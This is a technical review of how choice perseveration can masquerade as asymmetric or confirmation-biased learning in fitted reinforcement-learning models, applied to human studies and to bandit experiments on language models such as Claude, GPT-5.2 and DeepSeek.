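For whole games, researchers have to rely on simulation. Harada (2020), in *Learning From Success or Failure*, recounts a 2018 simulation study in which Katahira showed that a tendency to repeat choices regardless of outcome produces a false positivity bias in a fitted learning model. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, replicated the result with a task from the human literature. Their simulated choosers learned from gains and losses at the same rate, 0.5, and had a choice trace with a weight of 1.5. When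 Sugawara and Katahira fitted a model with separate learning rates for gains and losses but no trace, the rate for gains came out clearly higher. With feedback on both arms, the fit showed a confirmation bias that the simulated choosers did not have.

Katahira also worked out how longer records can distinguish asymmetric learning rates from a choice trace. The Rescorla-Wagner update can be written as $(1-\alpha)\,Q + \alpha\,r$, so each new outcome multiplies the influence of all earlier ones by $1-\alpha$. If the learning rates are 0.5 for gains and 0.2 for losses, half of the old value remains after a win and 80% remains after a loss. The influence of an earlier outcome therefore depends on whether the latest one was good. A choice trace does not create this interaction in the score.

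### The reverse error

Fitting a repetition term without separate learning rates for wins and losses produces the opposite mistake, attributing a moderate repetition bias to a learner that has none. A learner that ignores losses and has no tendency to repeat, with $\beta\,\alpha^+ = 2.2$ and $\alpha^- = 0$, repeats with probability 0.90 after a first win and 0.50 after a first loss. In a model with one learning rate and a repetition bonus $\kappa$, the score for repeating is $\beta\,\alpha + \kappa$ after a win and $-\beta\,\alpha + \kappa$ after a loss. Setting both $\beta\,\alpha$ and $\kappa$ to 1.1 gives scores of 2.2 and 0, which reproduce the two probabilities exactly.

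More generally, the two descriptions agree after one outcome whenever

$$\kappa = \frac{\beta\,(\alpha^+ - \alpha^-)}{2}$$

and the single learning rate is the average of the other two. A gap between learning rates and a repetition bonus are thus interchangeable at this point. The exchange is not quite symmetrical, because learning rates cannot be negative. Any asymmetric learner can be rewritten as a symmetric one with a bonus, but the chooser that repeats with probability 0.9 after a loss would need a loss learning rate below zero.

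The two learners differ when the first choice wins, the chooser repeats it, and it then loses. The learner that ignores losses repeats the choice again with probability 0.90. The symmetric learner with the bonus does so with probability between 0.50 and 0.75, depending on the individual values of the learning rate $\alpha$ and the inverse temperature $\beta$, whose product is 1.1. The two can therefore be distinguished in a record with enough such sequences.

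Sugawara and Katahira found this error in simulated games as well. They simulated learners with rates of 0.5 for gains and 0.2 for losses and no choice trace, then fitted a model with a trace and a single rate. The fitted trace weight was positive, and it became negative when they swapped the two rates so that losses counted for more. A learner that overweights losses can therefore look like one that tends to alternate.

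They solved this with a hybrid model that included both separate learning rates and a choice trace. In their simulations, the model recovered the true parameters whichever process had generated the choices.

### What happened to the asymmetry in people

Sugawara and Katahira then turned to data from people. They used data from Palminteri and colleagues, whose *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017) had reported that people learn more from outcomes that confirm their choices. The task had four pairs of symbols per session, and each pair was shown 24 times. In one pair, both symbols had a 50% chance of reward. In two pairs, the chances were 75% and 25%, and in the last they were 83% and 17% and swapped halfway through. Sugawara and Katahira also ran a version of this task online with 143 people, and used data from Niv and colleagues, who had used asymmetric learning to explain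 why people seek or avoid risk.

The table gives the p-values for the apparent bias under three fitted models, all with separate learning rates for gains and losses. The first has no repetition term, the second has a bonus for the last choice only, and the third has a gradual choice trace.

| Data | No repetition term | Last choice only | Choice trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palminteri and colleagues, 20 people, feedback on the chosen arm | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
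| Palminteri and colleagues, 20 people, feedback on both arms | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Online experiment, 143 people, feedback on the chosen arm | below 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Online experiment, 143 people, feedback on both arms | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.36 |
| Niv and colleagues, 16 people | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

In the first row, people seemed to learn more from gains than from losses until the model included a choice trace. A p-value of 0.88 from 20 people is weak evidence that no gap exists, since a small experiment can easily miss one. But Sugawara and Katahira also tested the change in the estimated gap between models and found that it shrank. The online experiment, with seven times as many people, gave the same result. It also shows why the length of the trace matters, since a bonus for only the last choice reduced the gap without removing it, because people's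 older choices also influenced the next one. Palminteri and colleagues had preferred their asymmetric learner to a perseveration model, but that perseveration model included only the latest choice.

The second row is less clear. Sugawara and Katahira concluded that these data did not support asymmetric learning, but the overall confirmation pattern remained significant at 0.03 with the choice trace included. The separate comparisons for the chosen and unchosen arms were no longer significant. The bias was much smaller, but this result alone does not show that it was gone.

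In the data from Niv and colleagues, people instead learned more from losses than from gains. The gap barely changed when Sugawara and Katahira added a choice trace, and the trace's fitted weight was close to zero. They suggest two possible reasons. The task included forced choices, which may have weakened the influence of past choices, and its options differed in risk. The support for asymmetry is still modest, because the asymmetric learner did not fit these 16 people significantly better than the plain Rescorla-Wagner learner did.

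Evidence outside the fitted parameters is also ambiguous. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* explained a strong preference between two equally good symbols by the overweighting of confirming outcomes, which makes an early win hard to erase. A choice trace produces the same preference without overweighting. In simulations from *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2025), choosers with a trace and symmetric learning developed strong preferences between equally good arms. They also adapted slowly when the good and bad arms switched, another pattern researchers had attributed to biased learning.

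### Does any asymmetry survive?

Palminteri replied in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023). He reanalysed nine experiments, with 363 people and 126,192 trials, from four papers including Sugawara and Katahira's. He fitted one model with separate learning rates for confirming and disconfirming outcomes, and another that also had a choice trace. Adding the trace significantly reduced the estimated confirmation bias, but the bias remained across the experiments taken together and in most of them individually. Hoxha and colleagues, who include Palminteri, consider that this analysis settled the debate in favour of both processes.

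That conclusion assumes that the hybrid model correctly separates the effects of the choice trace from those of unequal learning rates. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran tested this assumption on ten experiments from the same four papers. For each person, they fitted a model with a choice trace and a single learning rate, then simulated 1,001 new sets of choices from the fitted parameters. They then fitted the hybrid model to the simulated choices. The fits showed a significant difference between the confirming and disconfirming rates in nine of the ten experiments, although every simulated chooser had a single rate. They also underestimated the weight of the choice trace.

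One cause is the fitting method. The original studies fitted their models with priors, including one that kept the trace weight close to zero. Participants had clearly positive weights, so this prior pulled the estimates down, and the fit attributed some of the repetition to the learning rates instead. Maximum-likelihood fitting, which has no such prior, made the false bias much smaller but didn't eliminate it.

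The other cause is too little data. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated one of the tasks at many lengths, using the average parameters of the people who had played it. Under maximum likelihood, the false bias shrank quickly as the task got longer but stayed significant until about 7,000 trials. Most of the experiments had between 96 and 720 trials per person. In short tasks, the fit underestimated both learning rates, especially the disconfirming one. Estimates of the confirming rate were accurate beyond about 600 trials, and those of the disconfirming rate beyond about 9,000. With the priors in place, cleanly separating the two processes took roughly 100,000 trials.

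The hybrid model succeeded in Sugawara and Katahira's simulations, but they simulated only one task and chose the parameters themselves. Vidal-Perez and colleagues used parameters estimated from people in a variety of tasks, which is the more relevant test for human data.

A strong tendency to repeat creates a large false confirmation bias, whereas a strong tendency to alternate creates only a small bias in the opposite direction, so a group average can suggest biased learning even when the average person tends to switch. Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated 2,000 choosers with an average trace weight of −1, which made alternation slightly more typical than repetition, and the group still showed a significant confirmation bias of 0.04.

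The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Suppose people with obsessive-compulsive disorder perseverate more than others but learn in the same way. In a hybrid fit, some of that extra repetition would show up as weaker learning from bad outcomes, and a study could report a learning deficit that the patients do not have. Vidal-Perez and colleagues give this as a hypothetical example, not as an explanation of any particular finding.

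A stricter test compared the bias in the real data with the bias that people who learn symmetrically but tend to repeat their choices would show in the same experiments. The absolute difference between the learning rates was significant in five of the ten experiments, and the difference relative to their sum was significant in four. Both measures were still significant when the ten experiments were combined, and the absolute difference averaged around 0.1. People therefore probably learn somewhat more from outcomes that confirm their choices, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than models without a choice trace suggest. The average of 0.1 is about a quarter of the gap estimated earlier with such a model in the 20 people who saw both payoffs (0.52 against 0.15).

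When Vidal-Perez and colleagues simulated choosers with a real confirmation bias and no choice trace, fitting the hybrid model did not produce the reverse error, a spurious trace. A hybrid fit to a short record is therefore biased only towards attributing repetition to learning.

### Learning as memory plus habit

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) goes beyond the question of how much of a learning bias is real and asks whether a Rescorla-Wagner process is needed at all to explain people's gradual learning from reward.

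In Collins's main task, people learn by trial and error which of three responses is correct for each picture in a block of two to six pictures. They can hold the answers for two pictures in short-term working memory, but not for six. The usual account is that a slow reward learner takes over when working memory is full. If that learner lowers the value of a response after every failure, it should avoid whichever of a picture's two wrong responses it has tried more often. Collins tested this prediction.

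In small blocks, people tended to avoid repeating their earlier mistakes. In four of the five data sets with blocks of six pictures, their errors in those blocks no longer depended on which mistakes they had made before. In two data sets, people late in learning were more likely to repeat an old mistake than to make the other possible mistake.

No combination of working memory and a reward learner that Collins tried could reproduce these errors, even when the reward learner ignored failures completely. Ignoring a failure leaves the response's value unchanged, but reproducing the errors required a process that made the failed response more likely. The best-fitting model replaced the reward learner with a slow process that moves the strength of the chosen response towards 1 after both correct and incorrect feedback. This process, which Collins calls habit-like, is a choice trace kept separately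 for each picture. The size of the step may differ after a mistake, but a mistake still strengthens the response.

This model fitted best in all seven data sets, which covered 594 people in total. Six of the data sets had fixed answers, and in the seventh, with 34 people, feedback was probabilistic, as in a bandit task.

In Collins's simulations of a two-armed bandit, a process that strengthens its own mistakes performed at chance when used alone, no matter how often the better arm gave a reward. When she combined it with a working memory that did track outcomes, the combined model's choices resembled those of an ordinary reward learner, with a stronger preference for arms that gave rewards more often.

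A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose one arm pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and that memory simply stays after a win and switches after a loss. On its own, memory picks the better arm on 80% of trials. Suppose also that habit picks each arm as often as the chooser has picked it in the past, and that memory and habit each control half the choices. In the long run, the share $g$ of choices that go to the better arm satisfies

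$$g = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5\,g$$

so $g$ is 0.8. Half of those choices come from a process that has never used a payoff, yet it favours the better arm four to one because it copies a history that memory has shaped. If a researcher fitted a reward learner to such a record, the habit would pass for knowledge of the payoffs.

Collins chose a task that makes working memory easy to identify, where people learn a separate answer for each picture. It is less certain that habit plays the same part in an ordinary bandit, where the same two arms return on every trial and one remembered outcome can guide many choices. In six of her seven data sets, the correct answers were also fixed, so people never needed to average over conflicting outcomes, which is what a gradual reward learner does best.

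## What have fits without a repetition term reported about language models?

Most studies that fit a learning model to language models' choices leave out the repetition term. Four of them describe their tasks and fits in enough detail to work out how a tendency to repeat could have affected the results. They cover language models from Claude v1.3 to GPT-5.2.

### Claude in four casinos

In early 2024, Schubert and colleagues gave the casino task to Claude v1.3, an early language model from Anthropic. In one casino both machines paid out 25% of the time, in another both paid out 75%, and in the remaining two, one machine paid out 25% and the other 75%. A win earned 50 cents and a loss earned nothing. They simulated 50 runs of 96 visits at a sampling temperature of 0, and fitted the plain Rescorla-Wagner model and a version with asymmetric learning rates to each run. The asymmetric version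 fitted better, with an average posterior probability of 0.93 against 0.07 for the plain one.

The average learning rate was 0.87 for better-than-expected outcomes and 0.10 for worse-than-expected ones. Each machine's value starts at the average payoff of 25 cents, so one win raises it to about 47 cents, and it then takes six losses in a row to bring it back below 25 cents. Schubert and colleagues call this an optimism bias and note that people had shown a smaller one in an earlier experiment with the same design. In the conference version, published later that year, they name the model as Claude-1.2 and report rates of 0.86 and 0.08.

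In one further experiment, the prompt also included what the unchosen machine would have paid. The fitted rate for that machine was higher for losses than for gains, the reverse of the pattern for the chosen machine. In a second experiment, the prompt attributed half of the trials in some casinos to "someone else". The fitted rates for Claude's own trials were 0.35 for gains and 0.08 for losses, but the best-fitting learner had a single rate for the other player's outcomes. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the bias disappears when the prompt does not imply that the language model made the choice.

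### What could repetition alone produce?

In a fit without a repetition term, a chooser that merely repeats its previous choices would appear to have the optimism bias. The earlier calculation with outcomes of +1 and −1 applies here because the values start halfway between a win and a loss.

Repetition alone would also produce the reversed pattern for the unchosen machine, because the pure repeater in the earlier calculation with feedback on both arms seemed to learn only from confirming outcomes. Perseveration also predicts Schubert and colleagues' finding that a learner with one learning rate for confirming outcomes and another for disconfirming outcomes fitted better than one with four separate rates.

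In the experiment with another player, however, a pure repeater would ignore the other player's outcomes. Both learning rates would then be about zero on those trials, so the fit would show no asymmetry. Claude did use these outcomes. Its regret, the reward it missed by not choosing the better machine, ended at 0.02 in casinos with another player and 0.07 in casinos without one. Claude also learned from its own payoffs in the first experiment, where its regret fell from 0.09 on the first trial to 0.05 on the last.

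Repetition combined with ordinary learning could explain all of this. If Claude learned equally from gains and losses, whoever had played, but also tended to repeat its own choices, the repetition would appear in the fit as a gap between the learning rates for gains and losses on Claude's own trials, with no gap on the other player's. The tendency would have to be specific to Claude's own choices. A language model that favoured whichever machine the record had named last would also tend to pick the other player's machine after a loss, so the fit should show a gap on the other player's trials too. The evidence against that gap is moderate, since the learner with a single rate for those trials had an average posterior probability of 0.77.

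Schubert and colleagues repeated the first experiment with seven other language models, including GPT-4, Claude-3 Haiku and four versions of Llama-2, and found the asymmetry in all of them. It also persisted with three or four machines per casino and with different payoffs. The pattern is therefore common, but these results do not separate the two explanations, because a tendency to repeat could also persist under these changes. Among the Llama-2 models, the gap between the rates was 0.21 larger in versions tuned on human feedback, and about 0.27 smaller in models with 70 billion parameters than in those with 7 billion. If the gap comes from repetition, the tuned versions would repeat more and the larger ones less.

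Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process could explain the fitted rates. They suggest disabling any neurons in the language model that encode negative prediction errors to see whether the optimism bias grows. Citing a 2022 review, they also state that experiments with people had not yet supported any rival explanation, although Sugawara and Katahira had published their reanalysis in 2021. Adding a choice trace might not have resolved the question for Claude, because even a hybrid fit could produce a false bias with only 96 choices.

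*CogBench* (2024), a benchmark of psychology tasks for language models, includes the same measure. It fits separate learning rates to choices in two-armed bandits and reports the difference between them as "optimism bias". Its learning model has no repetition term, so a language model could score as optimistic just by repeating its earlier choices.

### Eight learners and a bonus for the first option listed

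Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama-2-70B-chat and Mixtral-8x7B on five bandit tasks from human experiments. The models first learned about slot machines in fixed pairs or triplets, and saw the payoffs of all machines in the group after each choice. They then chose between new pairings without feedback.

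Hayes and colleagues compared eight learners, which differed in three ways:

- whether a payoff counted partly in relation to the other payoffs on the same trial;
- whether confirming and disconfirming outcomes had separate learning rates;
- whether the inverse temperature differed between the two phases.

The choice rule included a bonus for the machine listed first in the prompt, but none for the previously chosen machine. The first-position bonus averaged 1.18, which gives the first of two equally valued machines a 0.76 probability of being chosen. The inverse temperature averaged about 20 in the learning phase, so the bonus is canceled if the second machine's value is about 0.06 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

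With the standard prompt, the average learning rate was 0.48 for confirming outcomes and 0.17 for disconfirming ones. Hayes and colleagues point out that a learner with this asymmetry tends to repeat its previous choices, and they use this to explain why a learner without relative payoffs still reproduced part of the language models' preference for machines that had done better than their partners. A choice trace would have a similar effect, because the language models had mostly chosen those machines most often. Repetition could therefore account for some of the gap between the learning rates, and perhaps for some of the apparent effect of relative payoffs. Palminteri had added a choice trace to fits of human choices a year earlier, in his reply to Sugawara and Katahira, but Hayes and colleagues' comparison does not include one.

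*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) uses three other models from psychology. They have parameters for learning rate, loss aversion, sensitivity to reward and punishment, and consistency of choice, but none for the effect of the previous choice. In an 80-round card game, the language models' share of choices from the better decks rose faster than people's. The language models must have learned something from payoffs to improve this way, but the rise doesn't show how much they also repeat their previous choices.

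### Two planets that pay equally

The planet task from *Rigidity in LLM Bandits* (March 2026) is a harder test for a learning model because in one of its conditions there is nothing to learn. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 play 200 runs of 100 trials in each condition. In the equal condition, planets X and Y both paid out 25% of the time. In the unequal condition, X paid out 75% and Y 25%.

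People divide their choices about evenly between equal planets. By contrast, at a sampling temperature of 0, DeepSeek chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 97% of its runs, Gemini-2.5 in 95% and GPT-4.1 in 90%. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%, and all three almost never switched after a win.

The language models' bias towards X on the first trial, described earlier, could come from the letter itself or from its position, because the prompt also named planet X first. Schubert and colleagues left X, Y and Z out of their casino labels because Claude tended to avoid those letters, so whether a model prefers or avoids a letter seems to depend on the model or the prompt. The bias had a limited effect on which planet a run ended up favouring. In the equal condition, X received 61% of Gemini-2.5's choices at a temperature of 0 and about 50% of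 DeepSeek's at a temperature of 1.

In the unequal condition, X was always the better planet, so the label bias makes the results hard to interpret. A chooser that started on X and switched planets after 2% of losses, which is DeepSeek's rate at a temperature of 0, would choose X on about 86% of trials without ever comparing the planets. DeepSeek chose X on 95% of trials, so most of its apparent skill at finding the better planet could come from starting there and staying.

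### An inverse temperature at its limit

Wang and colleagues fitted a Rescorla-Wagner model with one learning rate and an inverse temperature capped at 5. In the equal condition, the group learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22 and the inverse temperatures between 4.998 and 4.999. The prior on the group inverse temperature was uniform from 0 to 5, so the estimates were near the cap because of the choices. They interpret this as slow learning combined with nearly deterministic choice, which turns early luck into a lasting preference.

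The fitted model doesn't reproduce the switching rates, however. Wang and colleagues recorded failures as 0 and report about 25 rewards per 100 trials, which suggests that they coded a win as 1. A planet that gives a reward on a quarter of trials then has a value of around 0.25. If the other planet's value is still 0, an inverse temperature of 5 gives a repeat probability of 0.78, but DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 stayed after 97% of their losses. A repeat probability of 0.97 requires a difference in value of about 0.70. Even with the highest fitted learning rate, a planet with a value of 0.25 would need four wins in a row to reach that difference, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening in any four trials.

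Either of two simple changes would close the gap. Raising the inverse temperature past its limit to about 14 would give a repeat probability of 0.97 and describe a nearly greedy chooser. Keeping it at 5 and adding a repetition bonus of about 2.2 would give the same probability but describe a chooser that perseverates. The published fit allowed neither change, so it cannot show which is closer to the truth.

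Wang and colleagues nonetheless write that the estimates reflect "genuine over-determinism in policy rather than a boundary-induced distortion". At the end of the paper, however, they treat the question as open, which fits the evidence better, and suggest adding perseveration and other terms to find out whether the ceiling reflects real over-determinism or a misspecified model.

A chooser with a constant 3% chance of leaving a planet after a loss would switch about twice in 100 trials. It would make at least 80 of its choices on one planet in only about 40% of runs, whereas Wang and colleagues report 95% and 97%. The switches must therefore cluster, most likely in the first few trials, and a constant bonus for the last choice would not produce that pattern.

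A greedy chooser would produce this clustering. If it starts on X, moves between the planets until its first win and then stays on the winning planet, it has three losses on average before that win. It would switch 1.5 times if it switches after half of those losses and 3 times if it switches after all of them. That is 2% to 4% of the roughly 75 losses in a run, compared with an observed rate of 3%. Such a chooser would settle on X in 57% to 63% of runs. Greedy choice can therefore explain much of the stubbornness in this condition without any perseveration. A choice trace that grows over the first few trials could produce something similar, particularly in a chooser that also responds to early wins.

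### Planets that change places

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, tested newer language models a month later on a task with two planets, E and V, in which the better planet changes. Each choice wins or loses 100 coins. A hidden state sets the chances of winning on E and V at 80% and 20%, 50% and 50%, or 20% and 80%. The state changes after 16 trials, or sooner if at least seven of the last ten choices match a target, which is the better planet if there is one. The three states follow a set order on the fixed schedule, and on the random schedule the next state is equally likely to be either of the other two. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 each played 200 runs of 250 trials per schedule.

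This time Wang and colleagues checked for label bias by reversing the order of the planets and trying other letters. The learning curves stayed similar, so label bias is a less likely explanation here than in the March study.

They fitted a learner with separate learning rates for gains and losses, then a second version that adds counterfactual updating. In the second version, a win on one planet also lowers the other planet's value, as if that planet had lost, and a loss raises the other planet's value. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets the strength of this effect. The learning rates in the table come from the first version.

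| Player and schedule | Lose-shift rate | Perseveration length (trials) | Learning rate for gains | Learning rate for losses | Inverse temperature | Inverse temperature with counterfactual updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
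| Gemini-3-Flash, random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| People | 49.5% | 2.9 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Perseveration length is the number of consecutive trials after a change on which the player keeps choosing the planet that was better before. It counts persistence from any cause, including slow learning, so it does not measure choice perseveration in the strict sense. DeepSeek's averages are longer than the 16 trials a state can last, so the count must continue past the next change, when that planet may be the better one again.

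The comparison between schedules is also flawed because the state on the random schedule can go from favouring E to a tie and back to favouring E. Under the paper's definition, the player's correct choices of E would then count as perseveration. About a quarter of the counted segments would be of this kind, compared with none on the fixed schedule. This may partly explain why perseveration length rose on the random schedule while losses after a change fell.

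### Three kinds of rigidity, or one missing term?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the language models are rigid for different reasons. They infer that DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly learns from losses, Gemini-3-Flash learns from them but follows its values too strictly, and GPT-5.2 is in between.

DeepSeek's fit on the fixed schedule closely resembles that of a chooser that merely repeats. As in the earlier calculation, which used the same outcomes and starting values, the fit gives a clear learning rate for gains and almost none for losses. DeepSeek stayed after more than 96% of losses and won only 84 of 250 trials on this schedule, when random choice would win 125 on average. A simple repeater would also do badly, because a state ends soon after the player settles on the better planet but lasts the full 16 trials if the player stays on the worse one.

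DeepSeek's parameters are also unstable. Its lose-shift rate was nearly the same on both schedules, but on the fixed schedule its fitted learning rate for gains was three times as high and its inverse temperature less than half as high. The product of these two parameters, which determines the repeat probability after a first win, changed much less, from 1.4 to 1.1. In the fit with counterfactual updating, the inverse temperature was 2.5 on both schedules. This fit gives little support for the idea, which the first fit might suggest, that unpredictable changes make DeepSeek choose more rigidly.

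Gemini-3-Flash's choices are harder to explain by repetition alone. Fitting them with a learning model that had no counterfactual updating gave nearly equal learning rates for gains and losses, whereas pure perseveration should have produced a gap. But the gap also depends on the fitted model. With counterfactual updating, the same choices on the random schedule gave rates of 0.38 for gains and 0.15 for losses.

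Adding counterfactual updating to the learner lowered the inverse temperature for every language model, by between 26% and 67%. With counterfactual updating, a win raises the value of the chosen planet and lowers the value of the other, so a lower inverse temperature is enough to make a repeat probable. In GPT-5.2's fixed-schedule fits, a first win creates a difference in value of 0.20 without counterfactual updating and 0.49 with it.

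Wang and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from this than in their March paper. They write that a high inverse temperature can reflect anything that makes choices consistent, including "unmodelled action repetition biases that are not value-based". They call for model comparisons that test such alternatives. Neither of their learners has a repetition term, so the lower inverse temperatures may still partly reflect repetition.

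The material needed to test three of the four studies directly is already public. Schubert and colleagues have released their code, Hayes and colleagues have released their data and code, and Wang and colleagues have released the choices from every run of their March study along with the fitting code. But as of October 2026, no one appears to have published a reanalysis of any of the four data sets with a repetition term. Fits of this kind also do not appear to cover any language model newer than the three in the reversal study.

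## What have fits with a repetition or win-stay/lose-shift term found in language models?

At least two studies, covering nine language models in total, have included a separate repetition parameter when fitting the models' choices. Neither fits a learning rate, so they cannot show whether adding this parameter would change the gaps that earlier fits reported between learning rates for gains and losses. They do show how much a fitted repetition bonus can vary and how many things other than repetition can produce one.

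### A repetition bonus measured in points

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on two bandit games that people had already played. In the simpler game, 45 people played ten rounds with each of 20 pairs of slot machines. In the harder one, 31 people chose among four machines for 300 rounds while the average payoffs drifted. Each language model played 300 ten-round games and 15 long games in each setting.

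The choice rule adds a repetition bonus, ρ, and an uncertainty bonus to a machine's estimated value. The uncertainty bonus is φ times the uncertainty about the machine's average payoff, and φ is positive if the player seeks out machines it knows little about. The inverse temperature β multiplies the whole sum, so ρ is in payoff points, and β × ρ gives the repetition bonus on the same scale as κ.

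The values come from a Kalman filter, a learning rule that updates faster when its estimates are less certain. Zhang and colleagues fixed its settings in advance, so in the ten-round game the learning rate for every player is 0.91 the first time they pick a machine, 0.48 the second and 0.20 the fifth. If a language model learns faster or slower than this, the mismatch can distort the estimate of ρ.

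The table gives the published bonuses and their equivalents in κ, calculated from the group averages.

| Player | Two machines: bonus in points | Two machines: κ | Four machines: bonus in points | Four machines: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, answer only | 0.6 | 0.12 | 6.6 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning aloud | −0.1 | −0.03 | 2.4 | 0.11 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, answer only | 1.1 | 0.29 | 10.9 | 0.90 |
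| Gemini-2.0-flash, reasoning aloud | 1.9 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3, answer only | 0.5 | 0.14 | −0.5 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning aloud | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, thinking off | 2.4 | 0.36 | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, thinking on | 0.2 | 0.11 | −2.1 | −0.22 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 3.9 | 1.50 | 12.1 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 4.6 | 1.93 | −3.7 | −0.38 |
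| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.7 | 2.78 | −2.0 | −0.27 |
| People | 1.1 | 0.47 | 5.5 | 0.92 |

With a κ of 0.47, people would repeat their last choice 62% of the time if two machines were equally good. With four equally good machines, a κ of 0.92 gives a repeat rate of 45%, compared with 25% by chance.

Points and κ can rank players differently. With four machines, o3-mini on low effort and GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash without reasoning all have a larger bonus in points than people do. But their choices follow the scores less strictly, so no language model exceeds people in κ. With two machines, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are far above people on both measures.

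### With and without step-by-step reasoning

Zhang and colleagues either told the three ordinary models to answer without explaining or invited them to think out loud. For o3-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash, they instead varied the amount of built-in reasoning before the answer. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons.

In the four-machine game, reasoning lowered the repetition bonus in four of the five comparisons. The drop was well outside the uncertainty of the estimates for o3-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash and Gemini-2.5-flash, but within it for GPT-4o-mini. DeepSeek-V3 had almost no bonus with or without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues describe the models' perseveration in this game as inconsistent, but reasoning changed it in a fairly consistent direction. Each estimate rests on only 15 runs, however.

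Reasoning also cut Gemini-2.0-flash's regret over 300 rounds from 3,686 points to 1,504, about the same as people's 1,509. The smaller bonus (κ) can't be the whole reason, since people had the largest κ in this game and still did as well as the best language models.

In the two-machine game, reasoning clearly raised the bonus for DeepSeek-V3 and clearly lowered it for Gemini-2.5-flash. The other three changes were small relative to their uncertainty.

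The published examples of models reasoning aloud suggest how it might weaken repetition. In one, Gemini calculates that machine 1 has averaged −7 and machine 2 about −5.7, then picks machine 1, explaining that it has tried that machine less often. Choosing an option because it has been tried less is the opposite of perseveration, though the written reasoning may not reflect what determined the choice.

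Zhang and colleagues also varied the sampling temperature of the ordinary models and found no significant change in the fitted parameters.

### Choosers that get a bonus without perseverating

Zhang and colleagues also fitted their choice rule to simulated algorithms that have no repetition term. One of these, ε-greedy, picks at random with probability ε and otherwise chooses greedily. In a 300-round game with two machines, the fitted repetition bonus was largest, at 12.5 points, when the algorithm was purely greedy (ε = 0). It was 9.5 points at ε = 0.1 and 0.8 points at ε = 0.8.

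The softmax rule can produce a repetition bonus when it is fitted to a greedy chooser. Softmax leaves some chance of switching when two values are close, but a greedy chooser always picks the higher one, so the fit adds a bonus for repeating to make up the difference. These algorithms keep selecting the same arm until new payoffs change their estimates, which is greedy choice rather than perseveration, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as choice perseveration.

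These simulations give a rough baseline for the language models. In the ten-round game, ε-greedy and two other standard algorithms had bonuses between 0.6 and 0.9 points. Without reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 had bonuses of 0.6 and 0.5, which are not evidence of perseveration. In the four-machine game, the paper gives two conflicting estimates for ε-greedy, equivalent to a κ of 0.67 or 0.78. The highest κ for a language model there is 0.90, so greedy choice could account for most or all of it.

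Only o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in the two-machine game are far above the baseline, and their large repetition bonuses have another plausible explanation. The uncertainty about a machine depends only on how often the player has picked it, falling from 10 points to 3.0 after one play, 2.2 after two and 1.8 after three. DeepSeek-R1's fitted weight on uncertainty, φ, is 3.6, so after its first choice the untried machine gains a lead of 25 points and R1 will nearly always try it next. If R1 then plays the better machine twice more, the uncertainty term gives the other one a lead of 4.4 points, which a repetition bonus of 4.7 points cancels. A player that tries both machines and then stays with the better one would therefore produce this pair of parameters without any perseveration.

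The fits without ρ support this reading. When Zhang and colleagues left out this repetition term, φ, the estimate of how strongly a model seems to explore, fell from 3.6 to 2.0 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 2.6 to 1.6 for o3-mini on high effort.

Predictions on held-out games support the same conclusion. For DeepSeek-R1, the typical probability that the fitted rule gave to an observed choice was 0.77 without a repetition term and 0.82 with one. A probit rule, which has no repetition term, reached 0.85. The probit rule gives more weight to a lead in value as uncertainty shrinks. A lead of 5 points counts about twice as much after five plays of each machine as after one, so choices favor the higher-value machine more consistently late in the game. The probit rule was also the best predictor for all six language-model settings with the largest bonuses in this game.

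### A hidden choice trace

In the four-machine game, past choices also affect the fit through φ. The filter's uncertainty about a machine depends only on the history of choices, falling when the player picks that machine and rising when the player neglects it. A negative φ therefore gives an advantage to machines that the player chose often and recently, regardless of their payoffs, much as a choice trace would.

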